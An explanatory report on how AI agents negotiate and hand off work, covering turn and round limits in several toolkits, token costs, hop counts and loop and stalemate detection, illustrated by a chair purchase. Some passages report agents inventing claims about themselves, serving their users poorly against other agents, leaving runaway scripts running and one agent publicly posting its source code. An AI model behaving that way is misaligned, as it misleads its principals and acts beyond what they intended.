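# Autonomy levels, round-trip limits and human override in exchanges between AI agents

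## What AI agents do when they negotiate or hand off work

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, towards a goal somebody gave it. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Most early agents worked with people, files and websites, but agents now also deal with one another. For example, a company's purchasing agent may ask a supplier's agent for a price, or an agent may finish its part of a job and pass the rest to another. An *exchange* is a series of messages between two or more agents about one task or deal. The *orchestrator* is the software outside the agents that passes messages between them and can stop passing them.

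In a *negotiation*, the agents serve principals whose interests differ, and each side needs something from the other. Either side may refuse, and a negotiation that ends without a deal may still have gone as it should. Research on bargaining software is older than today's language models. *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (de Jonge, 2025), written for students of the field, has chapters on game theory and on modelling the opponent. A *handoff* is the transfer of a task, with its context, from one agent to another that continues it, and it has failed if no agent holds the task at the end. Both agents usually serve the same principal.

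Agents have already negotiated over real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees an agent each and a $100 budget, after a short interview about what they wanted to buy and sell. Software looped through the agents at random and let each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents had no set bargaining procedure and wrote in ordinary language. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

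Handoffs are more routine than negotiations. Anthropic reports that agents in products such as its coding tool, Claude Code, increasingly pass part of their work to "subagents", other copies of Claude that work in parallel. *Running agents*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, explains that when a model requests a handoff, the software switches the current agent, updates the input and runs its loop again. By default the new agent receives the raw transcript, though developers can filter it or have the software collapse it into one message.

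When one agent hands work to another, the information it passes on matters more than the switch itself. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, describes a handoff as "a data contract before it is a workflow step". AWS recommends always passing on a description of the task, the work already done, any stored notes and the reason for the handoff. An agent that receives less has to send extra messages asking for the missing facts or guess them, which leads to errors.

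### An order for 40 chairs

Suppose an office needs 40 chairs before new staff arrive on 1 March. It instructs a buying agent to pay no more than $150 a chair. The supplier's agent opens at $180 and may go down to $130. Any price from $130 to $150 would suit both the office and the supplier, but neither agent has access to the other side's limit. The office wants a low price and early delivery, while the supplier wants a high price and a delivery date that fits its lorry schedule.

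Once the two agents settle on a price, the buying agent hands the job of arranging delivery to a scheduling agent, which also works for the office. The scheduling agent has to find a day when the goods lift is free and someone can sign for 40 boxes, then confirm it with the supplier. This exchange involves three agents and two principals, with a negotiation followed by a handoff.

The office and the supplier can each run their own software without needing a single orchestrator to control both. Agents from different firms can connect through a shared standard such as the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. The A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* describes the remote agent as "opaque", meaning that the client does not need to know about its memory, tools or inner workings. The office can therefore count messages and stop sending them, but it cannot inspect the supplier's agent to find the lowest price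 it would accept.

### The path of one message

AG2, an open-source framework for building conversations between agents, documents the path closely. Here the buying agent opens by asking for a price on 40 chairs. Following AG2's *Initiate Chat*, which covers the framework's older "Classic" version, the message travels like this:

1. The software adds the message to the stored history and passes it to the supplier's agent with a request for a reply.
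2. The supplier's agent checks whether the message meets a condition for ending the conversation, and whether a person should answer instead.
3. If the conversation goes on, the agent carries out any waiting tool calls or code, such as a stock lookup, or has its model write a reply from the history.
4. The software sends the reply back and adds it to the history.
5. Once both agents have spoken, the software checks whether the conversation has reached its maximum length. If it has not, the software asks the buying agent for its next message.

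A second, smaller loop can run inside step 3. Anthropic describes it in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude. The model receives the prompt, its standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the history so far. It may then answer in text or request a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool. GitHub's *The agent loop*, on the company's coding agent, calls the surrounding program "purely mechanical" because it runs the tools that the model requests and calls the model again.

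An agent working alone stops when it gives an answer that requests no tools. When two agents are exchanging messages, that answer reaches the other agent as a new message and starts its loop. Even a thank-you note or "nothing further from our side" will draw a reply unless a rule intercepts it first.

Human negotiators get tired or run out of time. A model runs only when software calls it, and it works from the text that the software supplies. It has no clock or running total of money spent unless someone includes these in its prompt, and it does not monitor the exchange between calls. A capable model may well infer from a long transcript that the talks are stuck, and write this in its reply. But the orchestrator will deliver that reply like any other message unless it has an instruction to treat it as an ending.

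Software can also keep agents running when they would otherwise stop. When GitHub's agent runs unattended, in what the company calls autopilot mode, and the model stops before formally marking its task complete, the software inserts a message that the task is unfinished and restarts the loop. This is sensible for a half-written program, but a similar message would prolong an exchange between two agents with nothing left to settle.

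The result can be a runaway conversation. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) calls the general fault an "infinite agentic loop" and defines it as a feedback path that keeps triggering actions that are costly or add to the system's state, with no effective limit. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations between paired models stayed coherent for a while, but then the models repeated near-identical sentences until a preset limit ended the run.

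### Messages, turns, rounds and round trips

Any cap needs a unit, and the units are confusing. A dialogue that Anthropic printed from Project Deal is a convenient test. An agent whose owner had asked it to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy posted that it wanted a bicycle. A colleague's agent offered a worn folding bike for around $75. The buyer's agent proposed $55, the seller's agent countered with $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

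That makes five messages. A *round trip* is a message and its reply, so the bicycle deal took two round trips plus a closing message that needed no answer.

AG2's *Ending a chat* describes two similar limits that count messages differently. In a two-agent chat, a "turn" includes one message from each agent, so a limit of two turns allows four messages. That limit would have ended the bicycle negotiation after the $65 offer but before anyone accepted it. In AG2's group chats, a "round" is a single agent speaking, so a limit of five rounds would have allowed exactly the five messages in the dialogue.

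Other toolkits count the steps inside an agent, which may take many to produce one outgoing message. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one call to the model, including any tool calls that follow, and Strands Agents uses nearly the same definition in *strands.types.agent*. Anthropic's SDK counts passes through the agent's loop. In its worked example, an agent runs failing tests, reads the code, fixes it, tests again and reports success, which takes four turns and produces one final answer. A limit of two turns would have stopped the agent before it changed anything.

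| Software | Its word | What one unit covers | What a limit of 5 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, group chat | round | one agent speaking | 5 messages |
| AG2, two-agent chat | turn | both agents speaking | 10 messages |
| OpenAI | turn | one model call and its tool calls | 5 model calls, perhaps for a single message |
| Anthropic | turn | one pass through the agent's loop | 5 passes, perhaps for a single message |

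The meaning of "turn" can vary even within one company. A second guide with the same title, OpenAI's *Running agents* on the company's developer site, counts an entire run, with all its model calls and handoffs, as one "application-level turn". In A2A, a message is a single turn. A Microsoft group-chat example for its Agent Framework picks the next speaker from the current round number, so a round there is one agent's contribution. In bargaining, "round" often means an offer and its counter-offer. An office that sets a limit of 5 for its chair purchase needs to know which unit the limit counts. Five rounds of offer and counter-offer would allow ten messages, but if the limit counts model calls, the agent might use all five to check a catalogue four times and send one question.

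### What could go wrong with the chairs

The most obvious failure is a bad price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, points out that once a firm authorises an agent to negotiate, the agent's offers and acceptances directly set the terms. The study compares agents' results with the outcome that game theory predicts for fully rational bargainers. The comparison is meant to separate cases where an agent creates value from cases where it gives value away to the other side or destroys it, through delay or by accepting a deal worse than none. The buying agent could give value away by paying $149 when $135 was available, or destroy it by holding out for $131 until the March date had passed or by agreeing to $160.

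It could do the last of these even though the office stated its ceiling at the start. When a history grows too long for the model, Anthropic's SDK replaces the older messages with a summary, and the company warns that specific early instructions may be lost. A ceiling stated in the opening prompt could be lost this way, which is one reason to store such figures outside the messages being summarized.

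*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) cites recent findings that agents serve users less well when they deal with other agents, and can fail to stay loyal to the users they represent. In those earlier studies, users took part only before the task began, if at all. The office would be using its buying agent the same way if it gave the order and then left the agent to work alone.

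Agents make some mistakes because they were never told something relevant. One Project Deal participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The buying agent could likewise order chairs without knowing that the office has 15 in the basement. Agents also make things up. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. This is harmless between friends, but if the buying agent made up a plan to order again next year to win a discount, the supplier might hold the office to it.

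The office might not notice that it had done badly. Anthropic secretly ran parallel versions of its market in which some people had a weaker model as their agent. The same broken bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant an even deal. These were volunteers trading cheap belongings with colleagues. A purchasing department might look harder, but a finished deal would give it little evidence that another agent would have got a better one.

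If the buying agent hands off the price and the date but leaves out that the goods lift closes at ten, the scheduling agent may book the lorry for noon. It may also send a question back and wait for an answer, even though the buying agent already treats the job as done.

### Where control can sit

People can limit such an exchange in several ways. A *stop condition* is a rule, checked while the exchange runs, that ends it when met. The simplest example is a *round-trip limit*, and products differ in whether they set one by default. An agent's *autonomy level* is how far it is set to act without its user's involvement, and its *authority limit* restricts what it may commit its principal to. *Escalation* happens when an agent or orchestrator pauses and puts a decision to a person. *Human override* happens when a person stops the exchange or replaces an agent's decision, whether or not the agent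 asked them to step in.

Round-trip limits, price ceilings and human review prevent different problems. A limit of five round trips will end a pointless negotiation, but it will not prevent the buying agent from accepting $175 in its second message. A firm ceiling of $150 prevents that, but still lets the two agents haggle indefinitely over the last dollar. Neither rule accounts for the chairs in the basement. A person might, if asked before the agent places the order. In Project Deal, the agents closed every deal without checking with their owners, an arrangement that Anthropic itself does not recommend for agents in the real world.

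## Limits on messages, handoffs, time and cost

A hard limit is a stop condition that depends only on a number, such as messages sent, seconds passed or money spent. Software can enforce one without judging whether the exchange is going well, so it still works when both agents are confused. For the same reason, it can also end a promising exchange.

Suppose the office allows ten messages in total for the chair negotiation. Its orchestrator would enforce the limit like this:

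1. Before the first message, it sets a counter to zero and notes the time.
2. Before each new message, it compares the counter with the limit.
3. If the counter is below ten, it lets the next agent write, delivers the message and adds one.
4. If the counter has reached ten, it passes on nothing more, records the reason and does whatever the developer chose for this case.

Products often check several numbers at step 2. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, lets developers build a "swarm", a team of agents that hand work to one another. Its *strands.multiagent.swarm* documents a check that takes the limits on handoffs, agent runs and total time, and returns a yes or no and a reason. The reason helps whoever has to fix the failure. If the chair order ran out of time, the office might look for a slow tool or supplier. If it ran out of handoffs, the office's own agents were probably passing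 the job among themselves.

The number of messages that get through depends partly on when the limit is checked. AG2 lets a developer cap an agent's automatic replies, and it checks the cap only when the agent is next due to reply. Suppose the buying agent opens the talks with a cap of two. Its opening message does not count as a reply, so it sends three messages, and the supplier's agent answers each of them. The chat ends after six messages, with the supplier's last one unanswered. If that message offered the chairs at $145, the office has lost a deal it would have accepted.

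A check between messages cannot interrupt an agent in the middle of its work, so the software also needs a time limit on each agent's run. The Python version of Strands Agents gives each agent 300 seconds and the whole swarm 900. Timeouts in the TypeScript version are "cooperative", meaning that the software sends a cancel signal, but a tool that never checks for it can run past the deadline.

Time limits also catch exchanges in which an agent stops replying. If the supplier's agent never answers, the message count stops rising and the exchange stays open. AWS warns that two agents can wait for each other indefinitely while every individual operation looks healthy. It advises developers to treat any wait beyond a set time as a suspected deadlock, and to have software reassign the task or alert a person.

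An exchange can exceed its spending limit by up to the cost of one call. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and the orchestrator receives the token count only when a call ends. The orchestrator can prevent the overrun by reserving the maximum cost of each call before making it.

### What happens at the limit

When an exchange reaches its limit, many toolkits return an error instead of a result to the program that started it, and any work the agents had done may be hard to recover. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on a developer forum, a user of OpenAI's toolkit reports that the agent had apparently completed some of its work, but neither its answer nor the last tool result could be retrieved, and trying one more step raised the same error. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on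 another forum, the user nirgi reports the same problem with LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, and wants to stop the agent just before the limit to save its partial answer.

LangGraph can do that. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how to add a count of remaining steps to the data that the agents share. When the count gets low, the developer's code ends the run normally and returns the current data. For the chairs, the data might show the supplier at $152, the office at $150 and delivery agreed for 26 February. A purchasing manager could settle the $2 difference in a minute with that record, but would have to start again if the run had returned only an error message.

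OpenAI also lets developers replace the turn-limit error with a final output prepared in advance, which they can keep out of the stored history. In OpenAI's example, the output apologizes for not finishing within the turn limit and asks for a narrower task. This is tidier than an error, but a fixed message contains nothing about the last offer. The developer would have to add it or pay for one more model call to write a summary.

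An exchange that reaches a limit can go to a person instead of ending. When an AG2 agent reaches its reply cap with its human input setting at "ALWAYS" or "TERMINATE", AG2 asks a person whether to continue or end the chat. With "NEVER", the chat ends at once. AG2's basic agent defaults to "TERMINATE", but another documented agent type defaults to "NEVER", so the developer's choice of type can determine whether AG2 asks anyone. AWS's reasons for bringing in a person include an exhausted retry budget, low confidence and high stakes.

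Whichever ending the developer picks, a limit stops future steps but doesn't undo past ones. The buying agent might place the order with its last permitted call and hit the limit before reporting it. If the office sees only an error and runs the task again, it could end up with 80 chairs. LangChain's *Graph API* describes a similar hazard in which software retries an interrupted step from its start and repeats whatever the step had already done in the outside world. LangChain recommends checking for an existing record before writing a new one, or attaching a unique key to each action. If both attempts carried the same order key, the supplier's system could recognise the second as a repeat.

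### Default limits in current products

Developers who set no limit get the toolkit's default, which ranges from a few steps to no limit at all. Defaults can differ widely even between language versions of one product. LangGraph counts "super-steps", rounds of work in which several agents may run side by side. LangChain sets the default limit at 10,007 super-steps in the Python version (10,000 in slightly older releases) and, according to its *Graph API overview*, 25 in the JavaScript version. Strands Agents is instead stricter in Python, where it has firm limits. It has none in TypeScript, where a developer who sets neither a step limit nor an overall timeout gets a one-time warning that the swarm could run indefinitely.

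OpenAI's Agents SDK limits a run to 10 turns by default as of version 0.6.0, according to Tessl, which hosts reference pages for software libraries. A handoff stays inside the same run, so passing the job to another agent does not add turns.

Microsoft's Agent Framework has different limits for different arrangements of agents. Microsoft's *agent_framework Package*, which predates the 1.0 release of these arrangements, ends a handoff workflow after 10 user messages by default. If the developer lets the agents continue without prompting a user, a limit of 50 turns applies. Group chats have an optional round limit. codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework*, an independent guide checked against version 1.2.2 of the core package, gives a default of 100 iterations for workflows that developers assemble themselves. The 1.0 release came in July, and Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns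 Reach 1.0* (2026) shows a manager agent directing two specialists under developer-set limits of 10 rounds, 3 stalls and 2 resets.

AG2's familiar settings are now part of AG2 Classic, which is in maintenance mode. The AG2 project directs new users to version 1.0 and later. In Classic, an agent without its own reply cap uses the default cap set in its class.

| Software | Default limit | What uses it up |
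|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents, Python | 20 handoffs, 20 iterations, 900 seconds, 300 seconds per agent | handoffs, agent runs and time |
| Strands Agents, TypeScript | none | agent runs or time, if the developer sets a limit |
| LangGraph, Python | 10,007 | super-steps |
| LangGraph, JavaScript | 25 | super-steps |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.6.0 | 10 | model calls |
| Microsoft, handoff (before 1.0) | 10 user messages, or 50 turns without a user | messages or agent turns |
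| Microsoft, self-built workflow | 100 | workflow iterations |
| AG2 Classic | a cap built into the agent's class | automatic replies |

These limits can interact. Twenty agent runs in 900 seconds leave an average of 45 seconds each, so a Strands swarm whose agents take a minute per run will run out of time after 15 runs. The defaults apply only within one company's software. If the office builds a swarm from its buying and scheduling agents, the limit of 20 handoffs covers those two agents but not anything the supplier's agent does.

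### What a long exchange costs

Every call to a model includes the history so far, so the cost of an exchange rises much faster than its length. In Microsoft's group chats, for example, every agent receives the full conversation before its turn.

Suppose every message has *m* tokens. The first speaker has no earlier messages to read, the second reads one, the third reads two, and the speaker of message *n* reads *n* − 1. The total input is therefore

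*m* × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *m* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

With messages of 300 tokens, a six-message negotiation needs 300 × 15 = 4,500 input tokens. A hundred messages need 300 × 4,950 = 1,485,000, or 330 times as many tokens for about 17 times as many messages. Each firm pays for what its own agent reads, so the office and the supplier would split the bill for the longer negotiation almost evenly.

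The formula leaves out the standing instructions and tool descriptions that accompany every call. If those come to 2,000 tokens, they add 12,000 to the six-message exchange and 200,000 to the hundred-message one. The fixed text therefore uses more tokens than the history in a short exchange, but fewer in a long one. Tool calls add to both, because the agent rereads everything on each pass through its inner loop. Handoffs can also add to both. If the scheduling agent receives the raw transcript of a hundred-message negotiation, it has to read 30,000 tokens before it can ask about the lift.

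With LangGraph's Python default and one message per super-step, the formula gives about 15 billion input tokens. In practice, the history would exceed the model's context window long before an exchange got that far. The default therefore offers almost no protection against a costly loop, and developers who want protection have to set a lower limit.

Caching cuts the bill considerably. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins the same way. This suits conversations because each new message goes at the end. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them costs nothing extra. In the hundred-message exchange, 59,100 tokens would be charged at full price, when each agent first reads each message, and the remaining 1,425,900 at a tenth of that price. The total would equal the price of about 202,000 full-price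 tokens, roughly a seventh of the original cost.

Even with caching, the cost grows faster than the number of messages. Doubling the exchange to 200 messages would multiply the bill by about 3.5, compared with 4 without caching. Providers also discard stored prompts after a period without use, so an agent that waits hours for a reply may pay full price again. Replacing old messages with a summary also stops the prompt from matching the stored one, but the shorter history may save more than the cache would.

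### Chains and branches

A limit on one conversation may not limit the task as a whole. Suppose the scheduling agent asks the supplier to deliver on a Tuesday. The supplier's agent adds $2 a chair for Tuesday delivery and sends the new price to the buying agent. The buying agent refuses the surcharge and tells the scheduling agent to find another day. The scheduling agent proposes Thursday, which also carries a surcharge, and the cycle repeats.

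Each lap adds only one message between any two agents. If every handoff opens a new conversation, each pair's counter restarts at zero and a limit of ten messages per pair is never reached. Counters that persist eventually stop the loop, but the total they allow grows with the number of pairs, from 30 messages for three agents (three pairs) to 450 for ten agents (45 pairs).

Branching can multiply the work even faster. If an agent calls three others, and each of those calls three more, down to a depth of four, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 running agents. One more level brings it to 364. A limit on calls per agent or handoffs per chain would reduce the total of 121 only if it were set below three calls or four handoffs.

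Limiting the number of steps does little to contain this. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* explains that everything triggered within one super-step runs in parallel, and the workflow waits for the slowest part before moving on. LangGraph also counts parallel work as one super-step. All 121 agents would fit into five super-steps, well within LangGraph's default limit of 25 in JavaScript. If the branching continued for all 25, the limit would allow about 424 billion agent runs. A smaller version of the problem arises inside a single agent. TanStack's *maxIterations*, documentation for an open-source toolkit, warns that a cap on model turns still allows many parallel tool calls in each turn, and recommends separate code to limit tool calls.

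Nesting has a similar effect. Strands Agents offers a tool that lets an agent create its own swarm. If each of 20 agent runs launched an inner swarm with its own limit of 20, the count limits would allow 400 inner runs. The outer time limit of 900 seconds would probably be reached first, which is a good reason to set a time limit even when the count limits seem sufficient.

One remedy is a single budget for the whole task. When one orchestrator runs every agent, it can keep a shared count of agent runs, tokens or dollars and refuse further calls once the budget is used up. Without a shared counter, each agent can divide its allowance among the agents it calls. For example, if the office gives its first agent 40 runs, that agent can use one and give 13 to each of three helpers. Each helper uses one and gives 4 to each of three more agents, and each of those uses one and gives 1 to each of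 another three. The last 27 agents can do their own work but cannot call others. The total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 runs, and it cannot go higher as long as every agent stays within its share.

### Hop counts

A simpler device for chains is a hop count, a number in the message that limits how many more times agents may pass the job on. In the delivery loop, the buying agent could send its first request with a hop count of 5. The scheduling agent subtracts one and sends its request to the supplier's agent with a count of 4. The supplier's agent sends the surcharge to the buying agent with a count of 3. After a second lap, the job reaches the buying agent again with a count of 0. The buying agent can then answer or ask the office, but it cannot ask the scheduling agent to find another day. The chain ends after six messages, no matter how many conversations the agents opened.

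The internet has relied on this idea for decades. RFC 791 (1981), the Internet Protocol specification edited by Jon Postel, gives each data packet a "time to live" of at most 255. Every router that forwards the packet must lower the number by at least one, and a router that brings it to zero discards the packet. This keeps packets from circulating forever when routing errors send them in circles. The field's designers meant it to measure seconds, but in practice it counts hops, and the newer version of the protocol calls it the "hop limit".

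Email is a closer parallel, because its loops consist of replies. If two people on holiday both set up automatic replies, each reply can trigger another. In RFC 3834 (2004), *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, Keith Moore recommends that automatic responders label their messages as automatic and not answer messages that carry such a label. Agents cannot adopt that rule unchanged, because all their messages are automatic and none would be answered. But Moore also recommends that holiday notices and similar responders not send the same response to the same sender more than once in several days, and suggests a default of seven. This works even if the other side does not know the rule, since each responder needs only its own records.

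Hop counts work only if both sides' agents cooperate. If the supplier's agent drops the count, or resets it to 5 in every message, the delivery loop can run forever. The owner of a single platform can prevent this. *Infinite recursion protection*, from the no-code app builder Bubble, describes a limit on how many times in a row workflows may schedule themselves or one another. Bubble's own software runs all the workflows, so it can count the steps and terminate anything beyond the limit. The office has no such power over the supplier, but it can borrow from Moore's second rule and count how often its own agents have received the same order number. As long as the order number stays in the messages, the office can withdraw on its own after the second lap.

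### Limits in prompts and limits in code

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it in the agent's instructions, such as "make no more than five offers". The model then has to count its offers correctly and stop at the limit. It may miscount in a long transcript or lose the instruction when software summarises the history. The other side's agent could also persuade it to exceed the limit, for example by writing that one more offer would surely close the deal, but such a message would not alter a counter in the orchestrator.

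A limit in the prompt is still useful because an agent that knows how many messages remain can plan for them. It might make its best offer while there is time for an answer, and knowing the limit changes how both sides bargain. Code outside the agents can then guarantee that the exchange ends. Microsoft combines prompt instructions with a coded limit in a group-chat example, where a coordinating agent has instructions to finish only once a researcher and a writer have both contributed meaningfully. The developer also sets a hard stop after four agent messages, which a code comment describes as a precaution in case the coordinator does not end the chat sooner.

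Limits in code can also fail to apply. In the same guide, Microsoft warns that when a developer writes a custom orchestrator for a group chat, the framework ignores the round limit and stop condition set in the usual place, so the developer has to set them again in the custom orchestrator. A short test with a limit of one or two messages would reveal the mistake before the agents are given money to spend.

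### When a limit cuts off good work

A fixed limit applies however close the agents are to finishing. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for developers who have hit the limit, says the cause is often an endless loop, such as two steps that each lead to the other. It adds that complex graphs can reach the default limit without a fault, and shows how to raise it to 1,000. The error looks the same in both cases, so someone has to inspect the run before deciding whether to fix a loop or allow more steps.

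Some evidence suggests that extra steps bring diminishing returns. In *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang and colleagues studied a single agent repairing faults in real software. Successful repairs took a median of 12 steps, while failed attempts averaged 21. The agent finished 93% of successful repairs before exhausting its budget, compared with 69% of all attempts. They concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help much.

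That result supports having a limit but gives little guidance on where to set one today. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so long runs would have a higher failure rate even if each extra step were useful. The study also used GPT-4 Turbo, a model far behind current ones, and its agent didn't negotiate with anyone. An office would learn more from its own records. If nearly all its completed purchases took fewer than 12 messages, a limit of 20 would rarely cut off a purchase that would have succeeded.

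Raising the chair negotiation's limit from 10 messages to 20 increases the maximum history that the agents reread from 13,500 tokens to 57,000, which is a small cost for a better chance of a deal on 40 chairs. Letting agents call three others at one more level of depth, however, can triple the total bill. A sensible office would therefore allow plenty of messages between two agents, keep branching shallow and cap total spending. If the negotiation reached its limit with the two sides $2 apart, the office would have the orchestrator pause and show the last offers to a person, who could grant another five messages or accept. Strands Agents includes a check for agents that keep handing a task back and forth, which could end a futile exchange well before message 20, but a developer has to switch it on.

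## Detecting loops, stalemates and finished work

Software has to examine what the agents send and do to tell a negotiation that is close to a deal from one that keeps repeating itself. It may find a *loop*, in which agents repeat steps without gaining any information, or a *stalemate*, in which they keep talking but neither side changes its position. It may also find that the work is finished and further messages serve no purpose.

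### Exchanges that ran on

In February 2026, researchers tried to trap agents in loops. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers probed agents that ran around the clock and had their own email accounts and a shared chat server.

The idea came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages and making them write more. The team then made four deliberate attempts, in which somebody other than the owner gave the instructions:

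1. The user asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
2. The user asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check caused a change. Ash started two background scripts that had no end and announced that setup was complete. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly described the waste, but left the scripts running.
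3. The user asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly. It ended the conversation on its own after about six minutes.
4. The user told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

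The nine-day relay used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so a spending cap might have let it run for weeks, while a one-day time limit would have ended it. A search for repeated text might have missed it, because the conversation kept developing. The agents designed a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash. They were following an instruction that required a question in every reply and gave no end point.

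In another of the team's tests, Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent had no way to mute incoming messages.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a trial in which AI agents ran small shops in the company's offices, staff sometimes woke to find that the shopkeeper agent and its AI manager had been chatting all night. One conversation moved from sales figures to "eternal transcendence", and a message in it gave the elapsed time as 12 hours 47 minutes. The agents often used words such as "final" and "complete", but they kept answering each grand conclusion with another.

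Anthropic says it eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting", but gives no figures for how often the chats occurred before and after. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which may be why neither ended the conversation. A rule in the orchestrator could have stopped them once both had declared the conversation complete, regardless of their prompts.

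### How common these failures are

Researchers often classify such failures with MAST, a 2025 taxonomy from UC Berkeley. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports MAST figures in which repeated steps make up 15.7% of failures, not recognising the end of a task 12.4%, and stopping too early 6.2%. The comparison may understate early stops, since a very long transcript attracts attention and a short one can pass for a success.

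*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also reports newer counts from its own tests of investigative agents. Step repetition was the most common failure for every model, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini-3-Flash. But repetition appeared in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and only 59% of its failed ones. A detector that ended a run at the first repeated step would have stopped most of that model's successful runs.

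Faults in the code itself seem rarer. *When Agents Do Not Stop* reports 68 confirmed loops without an effective limit, found in 47 (0.7%) of the 6,549 agent projects searched on GitHub. Fourteen of the 68 were chats between agents with no cap on turns. In 26, stopping depended on what the model wrote, which the study does not count as a limit because the model may never write the output needed to end the loop. For example, a virtual assistant from NVIDIA responded to each empty answer by adding a request for "a real output" and calling the model again, with no cap on retries.

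The search covered only faults visible in source code. It left out agents that keep talking without making progress, so it provides little evidence of how often exchanges like the one in Anthropic's shop occur.

### Repeated actions and handoffs

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating an earlier tool call with identical arguments and receiving the same result. In its example, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times. It never marks the one it finds as visited, so it gets the same coordinates each time. If the result had changed, the repeated search would not have counted as a loop.

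The definition is easy to check by machine, but it can flag sensible waiting as a loop. If the goods lift is fully booked, the scheduling agent might check the calendar every hour in case somebody cancels, and each check of an unchanged calendar would be flagged. The office could allow a fixed number of these checks, or have the calendar software notify the agent of changes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to find repeats. The software can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each action and its result and compare it with the hashes from recent steps, but this finds only exact repeats. To find near repeats, it can turn each action into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flag consecutive actions whose similarity exceeds 0.95.

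Neither method works well for bargaining. "Could you do $140?" and "Would $140 work for you?" have different hashes but make the same offer. "We can pay $140 a chair" and "We can pay $145 a chair" may have very similar embeddings, although the second is a $5 concession. An orchestrator for the chair negotiation would do better to extract the price, quantity and date from each message and compare those.

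Strands Agents instead checks which agents have been working. Its documentation shows a rule that requires at least three different agents among the last eight to run. Suppose A is the office's buying agent, B its scheduling agent and C a budget agent that approves extra charges:

| Last eight agents | Different agents | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 2 | stops the swarm |
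| A B C A B C A B | 3 | lets it continue |
| A B A B A B A C | 3 | lets it continue |

The rule catches two agents passing a job back and forth, but misses a cycle of three. It also misses a loop between two agents while a single call to the budget agent remains in the window. Raising the minimum to four agents would catch the three-agent cycle, but would also stop every team of three at its eighth step, even if the work was going well. For the same reason, a minimum of three is unsuitable for a swarm with only the buying and scheduling agents.

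The sequence in which agents act doesn't show whether they are making progress. A and B may be alternating because they keep refusing the same Tuesday delivery, or because one is drafting a contract and the other is correcting it. To tell these apart, the orchestrator could store the state of the task along with the agent's name. If the scheduling agent receives the same order for a third time, with the same date and surcharge, that is good evidence of a loop, no matter how many agents took part.

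### Positions that stop moving

Agents in a stalemate may write something new in every message, so the detector has to track their positions rather than look for repeated text. The simplest rule ends an exchange after a set number of rounds in which no position changes.

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) used such a rule in a simulation of the film *12 Angry Men*. Twelve agents played jurors in a murder trial and voted every 12 turns. The software declared a hung jury after three consecutive voting rounds with no changed votes. Seventeen of the 18 deliberations ended this way, after 36 to 84 of the 150 turns allowed. The other reached a unanimous not-guilty verdict after 64 turns and six vote changes.

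The rule saved a lot of computation, but the simulation does not show how often it stopped too soon. Ersoz treats 36 turns without a change as a genuine impasse. Testing that would have required letting some of the stopped juries continue to turn 150 and counting how many reached a verdict. The simulation used GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, both well behind current models, and newer models may change their votes more or less readily.

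Agents can also change positions without making progress. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which concerns debates between two agents, has separate rules for two patterns. If the agents keep answers A and B round after round, the debate is deadlocked. If they swap answers and then swap back, going from AB to BA to AB, more rounds are also pointless, but a rule that checks only for unchanged answers would miss this. In either case the software ends the two-agent debate and moves the question to another stage.

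A rule that ends price talks only when offers stop changing can miss a stalemate in which agents make tiny concessions. Suppose the office offers $140 and the supplier asks for $148. If each side moves by one cent per round trip, they will need 400 round trips to meet, and the rule will never apply. The office could instead end the talks if the gap has narrowed by less than $1 over three round trips. This would catch both fixed positions and one-cent concessions.

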